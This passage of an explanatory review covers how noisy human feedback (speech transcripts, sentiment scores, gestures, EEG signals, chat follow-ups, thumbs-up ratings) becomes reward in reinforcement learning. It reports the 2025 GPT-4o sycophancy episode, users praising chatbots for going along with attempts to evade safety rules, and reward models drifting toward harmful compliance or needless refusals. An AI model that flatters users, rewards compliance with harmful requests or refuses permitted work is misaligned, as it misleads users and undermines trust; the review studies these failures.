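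### A hundred remarks in 20,000 episodes

Jeon and colleagues trained the robot in simulation, with a person speaking into a microphone, and used a physical robot only for a demonstration. Each run lasted 20,000 episodes. In one condition the trainer commented on 100 consecutive episodes early in training, and in another on 10 episodes out of every 2,000. A third condition had no voice feedback. The researchers ran each condition 30 times and counted how many runs ended with the optimal policy.

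With the Adam optimiser (the rule that adjusts the network after each error), 29 of 30 runs with early feedback succeeded, compared with 22 of 30 without voice feedback. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. Three other optimisers gave smaller gains of two to four runs in 30. All four did better with early feedback, so the benefit is probably real.

The experiment is good evidence that voice feedback can help despite errors, but it shows almost nothing about how many wrong rewards the robot can tolerate. Even if 17 of the 100 remarks had produced wrong rewards, that would be fewer than one wrong reward in 1,000 episodes. After the comments stopped, the robot had more than 19,000 episodes of correct task reward in which to unlearn any false praise. No condition used perfectly transcribed remarks, so how much harm the errors did is unknown. None used random feedback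 of the same size either, so the larger rewards early in training may have helped regardless of what the trainer said.

Spreading the remarks over the whole training did not help. With Adam, only 60% of those runs succeeded, fewer than without any voice feedback. The difference is four runs out of 30, which could easily be chance, but Jeon and colleagues also saw spikes in the network's prediction error in this condition and attributed them to the intermittent feedback. That explanation is plausible even if the praise is always correct, because the reward for a level table is usually 0.5 but rises to 1.3 for a few episodes, which changes the values the network has to predict. Early feedback causes the same inconsistency, but the network has the rest of the training to settle.

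### How well recognisers hear in 2025 and 2026

The 86% figure came from a service from around 2020. Newer tests mostly report word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text. If errors occur independently, a 5% word error rate means that 0.95³ ≈ 86% of three-word phrases are transcribed correctly, so the older figure seems comparable to today's results for clear English.

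Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues tested eleven current recognisers on live-streamed speech in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026). Most of their English results come from a single reader on the research team, though they also ran some tests on public recordings of many speakers. The researchers work for a company, heylemon.ai. For children, *KIRA* (2026) compares seven recognisers on a public collection of English speech, and *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) cites earlier results on Dutch for Whisper, OpenAI's open recogniser. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reviews recordings from head-mounted cameras in American homes.

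| Speech | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| English read aloud in a quiet room | 3.9–13.6% | Mansoor and colleagues |
| Whispered English, same reader | 4.2–46.6% | Mansoor and colleagues |
| Distant microphone, several people talking | 38.7–94.9% | Mansoor and colleagues |
| Children, English, before any tuning | 13.9–38.1% | *KIRA* |
| Children, Dutch, Whisper before any tuning | 9.4–43% | *Transcribing Children's Speech* |
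| Adults at home | 30–37% | *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* |
| Children at home | 21–111% | *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* |

Word error rate can exceed 100% because extra words inserted by the recogniser count as errors. Training on children's voices reduced the error rate of the best recogniser in *KIRA* from 13.9% to 8.8%.

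Accents and dialects widen the range of error rates further. In *AISHELL6-whisper* (2025), Whisper's word error rate on English speakers from the United States and Singapore ranged from about 5% to 19%, depending on accent and whether they whispered. On Emirati Arabic, Mansoor and colleagues found rates between 48.8% and 61.8%, though the dialect's lack of a standard spelling may account for part of that. For a robot, these errors are systematic and last throughout training.

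These error rates do not translate directly into wrong rewards. Mansoor and colleagues count "seven" in place of "7" as an error, but this does not affect a sentiment score. Dropping the "not" from "not good" reverses the reward, while dropping the whole remark leaves the robot with no feedback. In the test with several people talking, most of the errors were missing words, so a robot in a noisy room would probably lose remarks more often than reverse their meaning.

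Speech recognisers with similar error rates on ordinary speech can differ widely on whispered speech. Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had word error rates of 7.4% and 7.3% on ordinary English, but 34.7% and 8.8% on whispered English. Nearly all of the difference on whispered English came from missing words. Among 107 other speakers, whispering raised Zoom Scribe's error rate by 24 percentage points and GPT-Live-Transcribe's by less than one.

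Quiet words sometimes never reach the recogniser because many systems first run a voice activity detector, a small program that discards any sound it doesn't classify as speech. When Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper behind such a detector, its error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. For another model, relaxing the detector's settings cut the share of missing whispered words from 32.2% to 5.7%, with no loss on normal speech.

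Removing the detector is also risky, because some recognisers produce text when nobody is speaking. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) reports that Whisper can add text in silent regions and after the end of a recording, and that two runs on the same audio may produce different invented text. In a system that scores every transcript, invented words become a reward for whatever the robot is doing, so friendly text invented during a long silence counts as praise.

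Language settings can also cause spoken feedback to be lost. When Mansoor and colleagues selected only English and played recordings that switched between English and another language, three of the eleven recognisers lost the other language in 86–99% of cases. If a bilingual trainer criticised a robot in English and praised it in German, such a recogniser could pass on only the criticism.

Speech recognition also delays feedback. The typical wait between the end of the audio and the final text was 313 to 760 milliseconds. A robot that makes two decisions a second may take one more action in that time, in addition to those it takes while the trainer is still reacting.

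None of these figures describes the remarks that trainers usually make. The English messages in the 2026 test averaged about 100 words, while a trainer's comment may have only one or two. A recogniser can use the surrounding sentence to work out an unclear word, but a comment of just "good" doesn't have one. The 86% from the table-balancing study does concern feedback phrases, but it is one average over 100 phrases on an older service.

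### When the words are right and the score is wrong

Even a perfect transcript must be converted into a numerical reward. The simplest sentiment scorers rate each word separately, so they tend to score "not bad" as criticism, because both words occur mostly in complaints. *Sentiment Analysis for Reinforcement Learning* (Deshpande and Fleisig, 2020) shows how much the choice of scorer can matter, although its text came from computer games and not from trainers. The agent had to find ingredients and cook a recipe, and it read a description after each action. Deshpande and Fleisig scored the descriptions for sentiment, multiplied each score by 0.1 and added the result to the game's own reward.

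Without sentiment rewards, the agent collected 24.7 points in total over 20 rounds of training. Adding rewards from a scorer that weighs words separately nearly eliminated what the agent could learn from the game alone. The total fell to 0.7 when the scorer had learned from film reviews and to 0.8 when a similar scorer had learned from won and lost games. With BERT, a neural network that reads each word in context, the total rose to 32.1 when BERT had been trained on film reviews and to 33.0 when it had been trained on games.

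Deshpande and Fleisig attribute this to the word-level scorers' inability to capture meaning. That explanation is probably incomplete, because the BERT versions also set every score between −0.7 and 0.7 to zero, and ignoring doubtful cases may account for part of their advantage. The researchers report one total per scorer and don't show how much the totals vary between runs, although a drop from 24.7 to below 1 is hard to attribute to chance. They also found that giving sentiment more weight made the agent drift away from its goal. When they removed the game's intermediate rewards, leaving only the reward for finishing, no version collected more than 0.7 points.

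They also tested human remarks, using chat between people playing other text games together. Players said "nice!" and "yay" when things went well, but the average positivity of their chat over the last 100 turns was 0.733 in games they won and 0.693 in games they lost. The correlation between positivity and winning stayed at about 0.1 or below. People who are enjoying themselves sound cheerful even while losing, so even a scorer that interpreted every joke correctly would produce a weak reward.

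A remark meant for the agent can mislead a scorer in other ways. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. The other player, the teacher, knew what each shape was worth and could type anything after each round. The teacher evaluated what the robot had done in 63% of rounds, described what was valuable in 34%, and said what the robot should have done instead in 6%. Some rounds contained more than one kind of feedback.

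Sumers and colleagues scored these messages with VADER, a sentiment scorer for social media posts, and multiplied the result by 30. "Keep it up excellent" scored +17, and so did "Top left would have been better", because "better" is a positive word. A system that used these scores as rewards for the robot's last action would reward a wrong choice as strongly as an excellent one. "I think Yellow is bad" scored −16, so the same system would punish a robot that had just correctly avoided everything yellow.

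Their remedy is to work out what each remark is about before using the score. The model assumes that

ζ = f · w + random error

Here ζ is the sentiment score, w lists how much the teacher values each feature, such as pink or square, and f lists the features the remark is about. For "good job", f counts the features of everything the robot has just collected. For "top left would have been better", f counts the features of the objects in the top left corner. For "pink squares are good", f marks only pink and square. The model then fits w to all the scores so far.

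Praise can still be credited to the wrong feature. If the robot collects two pink squares and a yellow circle and the teacher says "good job", the model credits yellow as well as pink. Later rounds usually correct this, because a round with yellow and no pink will earn no praise. But if yellow and pink always appear together, praise can't show which one the teacher wants. The program that classifies the teacher's remarks by type also makes mistakes, and scored 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

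Teachers also leave out words that seem obvious. "Top left" and "pink circles" score as neutral because they contain no praise, but the teachers meant that these were good. Sumers and colleagues built a second version that treats neutral remarks as positive and lowers the value of features the teacher does not mention. In live tests with new teachers, the literal version scored 34.7% of the maximum and the second version 42.8%. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score, reached 44.3%. A third version, a neural network trained on the earlier games to predict values directly from the messages, did about as well as the literal one. It mishandled negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

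Treating neutral remarks as positive feedback worked because these teachers mostly named things to collect. It would fail if a parent said "the stove!" to warn a household robot away from it.

No single score represents a mixed remark well. "You lifted it smoothly, but too high" might average out to 0, which the learning algorithm cannot distinguish from no feedback. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) includes this problem among its objections to reducing comments to numbers, because the conversion can be unclear or arbitrary.

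### Language models in place of sentiment scorers

Large language models can use context that a sentiment scorer ignores. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers systems that use feedback directly as text and systems that convert it into a training signal.

Tarakli, Vinanzi and Di Nuovo (2024), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, took the second route with a robot learner. According to the description of its code, *Evaluative Corrective Guidance LAnguage as reInfoRcement (ECLAIR)*, a language model sorts spoken feedback into an evaluation, a correction and guidance for the next action, so "Top left would have been better" need not count as praise for going right. Urcelay et al. (2026), in *From Words to Rewards*, use a language model to turn free comments into labels for individual states, and train a reward model on the labels.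 This addresses the mixed remark, because the lift can get a good label and the final height a bad one. In studies with human participants, they report that their method performed significantly better than earlier methods and needed fewer interactions. Final performance does not measure how many remarks the language model misread during training.

Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, used human feedback in two ways to improve a humanoid robot's gestures. People watched videos of the robot, gave ratings and could add comments such as "arms barely moved". The researchers used the ratings to retrain the language model that produced the gestures. The model also summarised the feedback, and the summary became part of its instructions for the next round. A summary can keep the detail that the arms barely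 moved, which a sentiment scorer would lose by reducing the comment to a mildly negative number.

Context also helps to some extent with sarcasm. Given the context that the robot has just broken a vase, a language model can infer that "well done" is not praise. But this inference depends on the model's own evaluation of the action. If the trainer wanted the vase gone, the model treats sincere praise as sarcasm, and the received reward reflects the model's evaluation instead of the trainer's. A language model working from a transcript also cannot reliably restore a "not" that the recogniser dropped.

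### What tone of voice adds

In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024) studied prosody (the pitch, loudness, rhythm and melody of speech), which a transcript leaves out. The 28 participants worked in pairs. One member of each pair taught a simulated robot to pick up a nut and take it to a squirrel without hitting any of three bombs, and could say only "yes" and "no". The teachers thought a program was processing their words and tone, but the other member of the pair was steering the robot without knowing the task.

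The researchers tested whether teachers speak more emphatically when an action matters more. For each "yes" or "no" they measured loudness, energy, pitch, duration and repetition, and compared them with the action's advantage. Loudness and energy correlated significantly with advantage for only three of the 14 teachers. The positive correlations were between 0.15 and 0.25, and one teacher had a negative correlation of −0.25. The data from all teachers combined showed no significant relationship. Pitch correlated significantly with advantage for one teacher, and duration and repetition for none.

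A correlation of 0.25 means one quantity accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. This probably overstates what tone contributed, because Knierim and colleagues multiplied each measurement by +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". A teacher who said both words equally loudly and used them correctly could produce a positive correlation through the words alone.

In a further test they trained TAMER on recordings of four teachers, once with words only and once with words and tone. For three of the four, the version with tone chose optimal actions significantly more often. The difference was not significant over the whole group, but with only four teachers a significant result was very unlikely. Because TAMER learned from recordings, the teachers could not respond to what the robot had learned.

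A second study recorded one person saying "yes" and "no" while playing three Atari games for ten minutes each. The higher the pitch of a "yes", the more points the player tended to be earning at the time, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.37. For "no", the correlations were negative, from −0.12 to −0.77. An agent trained on the recordings scored higher in all three games when it used the voice as well as the play, with 1,781 points instead of 1,235 in *Space Invaders*. But the comparison added words and tone together, so tone may have contributed little of the gain, and the reported scores came from the best of three training runs. The study also had only one speaker, so it can't show whether pitch works the same way in other people.

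The clearest finding was that 13 of the 14 teachers differed significantly in loudness and energy between "yes" and "no", with "no" the louder word. Part of the difference may come from the sounds, since "yes" ends in a soft hiss, and the researchers had also asked teachers to speak as they would to a two-year-old. A voice activity detector that discards quiet sounds would therefore lose more praise than criticism, and that imbalance can teach a robot to stand still.

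## Gestures, brain signals and chat messages as feedback

A robot with a camera as well as a microphone can recover some of the remarks it mishears, because motor noise that drowns out a trainer's voice does not hide a raised hand. Software can also detect feedback that people do not give deliberately, by looking for disapproval in a person's brain activity or inferring it from what a chatbot user types next.

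### Merging speech and gesture

*Multi-modal Integration of Dynamic Audiovisual Patterns for an Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (Cruz, Parisi and colleagues, 2016) added a depth camera to the speech-guided cleaning robot described earlier. A trainer could give seven instructions, such as "go left", "get" and "clean", by voice, by gesture or by both at once. These instructions are advice about the next action, not rewards. A misread instruction causes one wrong step, but the robot still receives the correct task reward afterwards. The method for merging the two signals would work just as well for praise and criticism.

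Each recogniser returns a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. For speech, the software compares the recogniser's ten best guesses with the known commands, sound by sound, and bases the confidence on the closest match. If the closest command has ten sounds and two of them differ, the confidence is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. For gestures, a neural network labels the hand movement several times a second, and the software takes the most frequent of the last five labels. If four of the five agree, the confidence is 4/5 = 0.8.

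The merged label is whichever label has the higher confidence. To get the merged confidence, the software adds the two confidences if the labels agree and takes the difference between them if they don't. Calling the result φ,

merged confidence = ln(1 + φ) / ln 3

Dividing by ln 3 makes the result 1 when both recognisers are fully confident and agree. Suppose the speech label is "go left" with confidence 0.8. If the gesture label is also "go left", with confidence 0.6, φ is 1.4 and the merged confidence is 0.80. If the gesture label is "go right" with the same confidence, the merged label is still "go left", but φ falls to 0.2 and the merged confidence to 0.17.

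The robot ignores advice below a minimum confidence and chooses its own action instead. Cruz and colleagues tried four minimums and got the best results with 0.25. At that setting, when speech and gesture conflict, the robot follows the one with higher confidence only if the two confidences differ by more than about 0.32. It would follow a spoken "go left" at 0.9 over a gestured "go right" at 0.5, but if the gesture were at 0.6, it would choose its own action.

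They then trained 100 simulated robots for 500 episodes each. With speech alone or gestures alone, the average reward levelled off at about 0.3 after more than 200 episodes. With the merged signal, it reached that value in fewer than 200 episodes and levelled off at about 0.4.

The source of this gain is unclear, because the recognisers made hardly any mistakes. The researchers had recorded each command four times and trained the robots on the recordings. The speech recogniser's only mistake was to classify one "get" as "go home", with a confidence of 0.5. The gesture network made mistakes only while the trainer's hand was moving from one gesture to the next. Merging would have corrected the misclassified "get", because the right gesture had a confidence above 0.84, but one correction could hardly have raised the average reward by a third. The experiment also doesn't show how the method would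 perform in a noisy room.

If the signals were rewards, merging them would turn many flipped rewards into missing ones. Suppose that speech and gesture each flip praise and criticism 20% of the time, independently, and the system sends +1 or −1 when they agree and 0 when they don't. They then agree correctly on 64% of reactions, agree wrongly on 4% and cancel out on 32%. A good action earns 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.6 on average, the same as with one channel (0.8 − 0.2). But the variance of the rewards falls from 0.64 to 0.32, so the agent needs about half as many reactions to tell good actions from bad.

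Neither confidence value is the probability of being right. A gesture network that misreads a wave the same way five times in a row has a confidence of 1, so the merging rule favours consistent errors over correct answers with lower confidence. A correctly recognised instruction can also be bad advice, as Cruz, Parisi and Wermter (2018) pointed out in *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a second neural network to predict the result of each action in each of the robot's 53 states. If the network predicts that the advised action would leave the robot unable to finish the task, the robot ignores the advice, however high the recognisers' confidence values are.

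This check can stop a trainer's own mistake as well as a misheard command, but it doesn't catch advice that merely wastes time. It also requires knowledge that makes the trainer less necessary. When the robot could use the predictions half the time, it earned more without a trainer than with a trainer and no predictions. When the predictions were always available, the trainer's advice made only a slight difference.

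### Brain responses to a mistake

When people see, hear or feel a machine make a mistake, their brains produce an error-related potential, a brief dip in electrical activity. Electrodes on the scalp can record it using electroencephalography (EEG). People don't have to press or say anything, so this kind of feedback could suit trainers who cannot speak or move. But the dip is small compared with the brain's other activity, and a program called a decoder has to find it.

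Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded the brain signals of five people as they watched a program play three simple games at one move every 1.5 seconds. Their decoder filters out very slow and very fast fluctuations and takes 0.8 seconds of signal for each move. It combines the electrode signals to best separate responses to right and wrong moves, then calculates how the combined signals vary together. A regression turns the result into a score, and the decoder counts the move as an error if the score is above a set threshold. In the simplest version, the system subtracts a penalty from the game's own reward for each detected error.

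The researchers measured the decoder by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a response to a wrong move scores higher than a response to a right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect decoder gives 1. The decoder scored 0.89 in a maze, 0.83 in a game of catching eggs and 0.77 in a game of steering a cursor to a target.

Xu and colleagues also report the decoder's accuracy in the maze for 12 people, separately for wrong and right moves. These figures can be converted into J, the fraction of the good-bad difference that survives. On average, the decoder detected 73% of wrong moves, leaving 27% unpunished (ρ+), and recognised 70% of right moves, punishing the other 30% (ρ−). The last column of the table is 1/J².

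| Person | Wrong moves detected | Right moves recognised | J | Feedback needed, compared with a perfect decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest J | 80% | 85% | 0.65 | 2.4 times |
| Average of all 12 | 73% | 70% | 0.43 | 5.4 times |
| Lowest J | 60% | 56% | 0.16 | 39 times |

The errors are partly systematic. The decoder correctly classified 77% of responses when the program moved to a wrong square, but 72% when it wrongly stayed in place. A program that keeps bumping into walls would therefore go unpunished slightly more often than one that moves to wrong squares.

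Training a decoder takes examples of a person's responses to moves already known to be right or wrong, which are not available for a task that nobody has solved. Xu and colleagues therefore trained decoders on one game and used them on another. In the maze, a decoder trained on the egg game scored an AUC of 0.81, close to the 0.89 for one trained on the maze itself. A decoder trained on the cursor game scored only 0.69.

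With decoded feedback, the program learned the maze 2.25 times as fast as without it. Before training began, each person watched up to 20 prepared attempts at the maze, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the decoded responses. This took an average of 506 responses per person, compared with 2,070 for feedback on every move. For the runs with feedback on every move, the researchers presumably reused recorded responses rather than collecting them live, because 2,070 moves at 1.5 seconds each take more than 50 minutes and the recording sessions lasted less than 15.

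Two features of the method limit the harm from decoding errors. The reward model treats each label as uncertain evidence of what the person would do. The weight of its reward also shrinks during training. After n episodes it is 3 × e^(−n/80), or about 1.1 after 80 episodes and 0.15 after 240. An early mistake can slow learning, but its influence fades as the program gathers its own experience. In tests with two people's recordings, the method learned faster than one that trained a neural network directly on the labels, and it learned more slowly without the shrinking weight.

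Xu and colleagues argue that brain signals also work better as feedback than button presses. They asked online workers to watch the maze at the same pace and press one key for right moves and another for wrong ones. The 87 workers correctly marked 57% of right moves and 42% of wrong moves. Excluding workers who labelled fewer than half of the moves raised these figures to 74% and 53%. But Xu and colleagues compared anonymous online workers with laboratory volunteers, and some of the shortfall came from moves for which workers pressed no key, which an algorithm could treat as missing feedback.

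#### Robot arms and replayed recordings

Two 2025 studies moved from simple games to a robot arm with several joints. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. They used EEG recordings from a public collection in which 12 people had watched a real robot make mistakes. For each person, they trained a decoder using only the other 11 people's recordings. The decoder estimated p, the probability that the person had noticed an error, and the arm received a reward of 1 − p.

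Most of the decoders were right 70–90% of the time, but a few were barely better than chance. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the decoded feedback. It never succeeded with only a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions, but succeeded in 54% of attempts when the reward also measured how closely it followed a good path. More accurate decoders generally led to better results, but Kim and colleagues report that moderately accurate ones helped too.

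Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings and varied the weight of the feedback. The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without feedback, 37% at a weight of 0.3 and 14% at a weight of 0.5. In the earlier study, the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best. The studies used different reward formulas and training lengths, so it's hard to say why their results differ. Success also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations around 0.4 in the later study, so smaller differences between weights may be due to chance.

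The later study replaced 1 − p with 0.5 − p. When the decoder cannot distinguish an error from no error, p is 0.5, and the old formula gives the arm a reward of 0.5 at every step, whatever it does. The same kind of surplus reward makes the corridor robot pace up and down instead of docking. With the new formula, the reward is zero when p is 0.5.

The people whose brain signals were used to reward the arm never saw it move. For the replayed signals to be useful, the software had to select a recorded error response when the arm did something wrong and an ordinary response otherwise. Neither paper describes how the software chose recordings. If it followed a rule, that rule determined which actions counted as wrong, and the recordings added only realistic decoding errors. The results would then show that the arm can learn despite those errors, but not that a person watching it could teach it.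 If the software played the recordings in order, the reward was unrelated to the arm's behaviour, and the gains need another explanation.

### A user's next message

Chatbot users often judge an answer without meaning to rate it. "Great job!" is praise, "Could you label the y-axis?" implies a complaint that the chart was incomplete, and a question about something else is neither. Given the whole conversation and some labelled examples, a language model can label each user message after the first as praise, complaint or neither. Training can then reward answers that drew praise and penalise those that drew complaints.

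In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this on two collections of real conversations. LMSYS comes mostly from people trying out and comparing chatbots, and WildChat from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. The researchers labelled every follow-up message in 108 conversations by hand. They counted four kinds of message as complaints: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something it had left out.

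Two of the researchers, who had studied the guidelines, independently labelled about half of the conversations and disagreed about some messages. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.74 for praise, complaint or neither, 0.70 for feedback or no feedback, and 0.60 when they also had to name the kind of complaint.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did much worse. It recognised feedback with 81.1% accuracy in short excerpts that always ended in feedback, but its accuracy fell to 41.6% when it had to label every message in a full conversation. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it marked as feedback were not feedback. Its accuracy at distinguishing praise, complaint and neither was higher, at 55.4%. The 41.6% and 55.4% figures cannot come from the same labels, because merging praise and complaint into one category can only remove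 errors. The model probably labelled the messages separately for each test, and the figures are best treated as rough.

Even when a chat message is correctly labelled as a complaint, it can be counted against the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues assume that each message is about the chatbot's latest answer, but acknowledge that users sometimes return to an earlier one. Late praise for a robot can likewise be credited to the wrong action.

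The amount of feedback in a conversation also depends a lot on what counts as feedback. In Liu and colleagues' WildChat conversations, 165 of 179 follow-up messages contained feedback. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-ups from the same collection, and 17% were classed as complaints, 1% as praise and 82% as neither. Liu and colleagues' sample was small and included many messages from long conversations, where complaints are common, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A request to add something to an answer can be a complaint about what was missing or simply the next step. If the user didn't mean it as a judgement, there is no intended reward for the software to recover.

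### Sincere praise for harmful answers

Liu and colleagues scored the toxicity of users' requests with an automatic service. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that users tended to praise the chatbot for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of the praised requests were attempts to get around the chatbot's safety rules, and users praised the chatbot to encourage it to continue. That praise is partly an instruction, like the rewards that Sophie's trainers gave to a bowl they wanted her to pick up.

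A labeller that marks these messages as praise is correct, because the users were pleased. But the resulting reward is wrong if the developer wants the chatbot to refuse harmful requests. In the terms used for robots, this is teacher error. It is also systematic, because it depends on what the chatbot did. Users praise it for complying with harmful requests but not for refusing them.

Suppose one request in 50 is harmful, and the users who make these requests always praise compliance and complain about refusals. Only 2% of all rewards are wrong, but they include every reward for answering a harmful request. Collecting more conversations would not help, because they would include more users who reward compliance, and a more compliant chatbot may attract more of these users.

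The tendency was slight, and the two collections differed in other ways. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were on average clearer and more demanding than others, which suggests that people often praised good answers to difficult questions.

#### Removing complaints about refusals

Peng and colleagues found the reverse of this problem, when users complained about a chatbot that had correctly refused a request. Their system uses a language model to sort follow-up messages into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, unclear, engagement and satisfaction. The model must choose "unclear" unless there is strong evidence for another level. Because explicit praise is rare, the system counts relevant follow-up questions as engagement, a mild form of approval. It also upgrades an unclear message if a similar message within two turns was positive, which added about 12,310 positive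 examples. The researchers checked only 20 of these upgrades and agreed with 90%.

The language model then reviews complaints about refusals and corrects the label if the refusal was justified. The system discards messages that are still unclear, leaving about 186,000 labelled answers. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, WildReward, on these labels. For each answer, WildReward estimates the chance that the answer exceeds each of the three lower levels. The reward is 1 plus the sum of these chances, so chances of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a reward of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 4.

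The review of refusals changed only 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, but without it the smaller version of WildReward learned to prefer compliance almost regardless of the request. On a test in which the better response to a harmful request is a refusal, leaving out the review lowered the model's accuracy from 90.4% to 28.5%. On a test in which the better response to a harmless request is a helpful answer, leaving it out raised accuracy from 72.0% to 97.0%.

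The same number of random errors would have lowered J by less than 0.01. The drop from 90.4% to 28.5% may exaggerate the effect of those 572 labels, because scores on the refusal test were unstable. Leaving out only the step that upgrades unclear messages lowered the score to 68.3%. Leaving out both steps gave 39.7%, a better score than leaving out the review alone. But all three versions did much worse than the full system on refusals.

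The review also has a language model, instead of the user, judge which refusals were justified. If that model is too cautious, WildReward will learn to favour unnecessary refusals. WildReward scored 72.0% on harmless requests with the review and 97.0% without it, which suggests that this happened to some extent.

With the same amount of data, reward models trained on conversations from ten times as many users also scored higher, as expected if some errors are tied to individual users, such as someone who complains about every answer. Adding users doesn't help with errors that most users share.

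#### Thumbs-up ratings at OpenAI

A rating button removes the need to interpret a message, but the person's judgement can still misdirect training. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

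OpenAI wrote that such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, and the company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update contained several other changes, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison that isolated the effect of the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed to the problem.

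Small trials before the release showed that users liked the new version, but they could not have revealed the problem, because approval in a trial is open to the same bias as a rating. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable test results and user trials.

### Whether complaints improve answers

Training on chat feedback has produced mixed results. Liu and colleagues first tried a method that makes praised answers more likely and criticised answers less likely. After training on feedback from LMSYS, the small language model Vicuna still scored 6.09 on short test questions, and its score on longer ones fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Mistral, another small model, improved on both after training on feedback from WildChat.

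They then used the content of the complaints. A stronger model rewrote each criticised answer, either with or without access to the complaint, and the small models learned to imitate the new answers. Using the complaints raised scores on the short questions in three of four comparisons, but lowered them on the longer questions in all four. In the worst case, Mistral scored 31.8 with the complaints and 51.7 without them. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already spell out what they want in the longer questions, and that training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following instructions.

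Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (September 2026) argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user complaints are useful, but that language models used as judges fail to detect the resulting improvement. The researchers planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user account instead of only inactive ones. A language model then revised each answer twice, once with a simulated complaint that explained how to fix the error and once without. They repeated the comparison with real complaints from chat users. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint.

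| Answers | Revising model | Resolved without the complaint | Resolved with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The same judging model then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at the cases where only the revision made with the complaint had solved the problem, so the judge should always have chosen it. For planted errors, the judge chose it in 54.6% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions and 80.9% when the smaller Qwen3-8B did. For real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%. The remaining cases include ties as well as wrong choices.

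Don-Yehiya and colleagues' explanation is that a model has trouble judging errors it could not have fixed itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen3-8B's revisions. Gemini chose the correct revision 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the planted error without help, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the complaint. Revisions made without a complaint also contained more stylistic changes, which Gemini seemed to favour.

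The results for planted errors are fairly solid: when people checked a sample of the judge's verdicts on whether an error had been fixed, kappa was 0.81. But the complaints were accurate by design, because the model that wrote them had also planted the errors. The test therefore measures how much a correct and specific complaint can help, but doesn't measure how often real users provide one.

For real conversations, kappa was 0.24. The paper's description suggests that this measures agreement between human labels and the judging model's verdicts, not between people. Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement if most cases fall into one category, but 0.24 is still a weak basis for the 70%, 89%, 26% and 53% in the table. It also weakens the claim that the judge overlooks real improvements. If the first verdict, on whether the complaint was resolved, is often wrong, some of the revisions that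 "should have won" should not have. The comparison also favours revisions made with the complaint, because it tests whether they did what the complaint asked, which could only be guessed at for the other revisions.

The researchers had also removed a large share of the real complaints beforehand. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has a fair complaint, but the original recipe may be fine for the next person who asks. A language model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints would apply to everyone asking the same question. Without this filter, a reward system would penalise many answers for not meeting wishes the user had not yet mentioned.

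Liu and colleagues also used language models to score their results, so the bias that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe could have hidden some of the benefit of the complaints. Nobody has shown that it did, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only how models revise answers, not what models learn from training on the revisions.

Another test used less informative complaints on a sample of the planted errors. Without a complaint, Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2% of them, somewhat more than in the main test. It fixed 80.8% when the complaint explained the solution, 65.9% when it only pointed out the problem and 59.5% when it said only that the answer was wrong. The last kind of complaint therefore gave about a third of the benefit of a full explanation, and software that turns a complaint into −1 keeps only the information that the answer was wrong.

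## Measuring the noise in a reward

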